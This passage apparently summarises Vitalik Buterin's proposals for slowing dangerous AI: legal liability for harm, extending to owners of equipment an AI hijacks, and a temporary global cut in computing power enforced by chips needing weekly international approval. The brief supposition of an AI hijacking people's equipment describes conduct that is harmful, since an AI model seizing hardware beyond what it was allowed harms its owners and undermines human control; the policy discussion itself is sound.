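The criticism he finds most convincing is that defence may take too long. If superintelligent AI could arrive within about five years, there might be no time to build the world he imagines for 2042. He proposes two kinds of regulation in response. The first would make people legally liable for harm, possibly including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for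 one or two years. Industrial AI chips could require weekly approval from several international bodies and stop working without it.

The pause would restrict everyone's access to computing power, including that of states. It would not necessarily cut the number of capable actors tenfold or a hundredfold, since existing models could still run on consumer hardware, which it would not restrict. Buterin also regards the pause as temporary, because he thinks laptops will probably be able to do in five years what supercomputers can do now. He would use the time to build defences, and argues that a year of urgent work can achieve as much as a century of complacent work.
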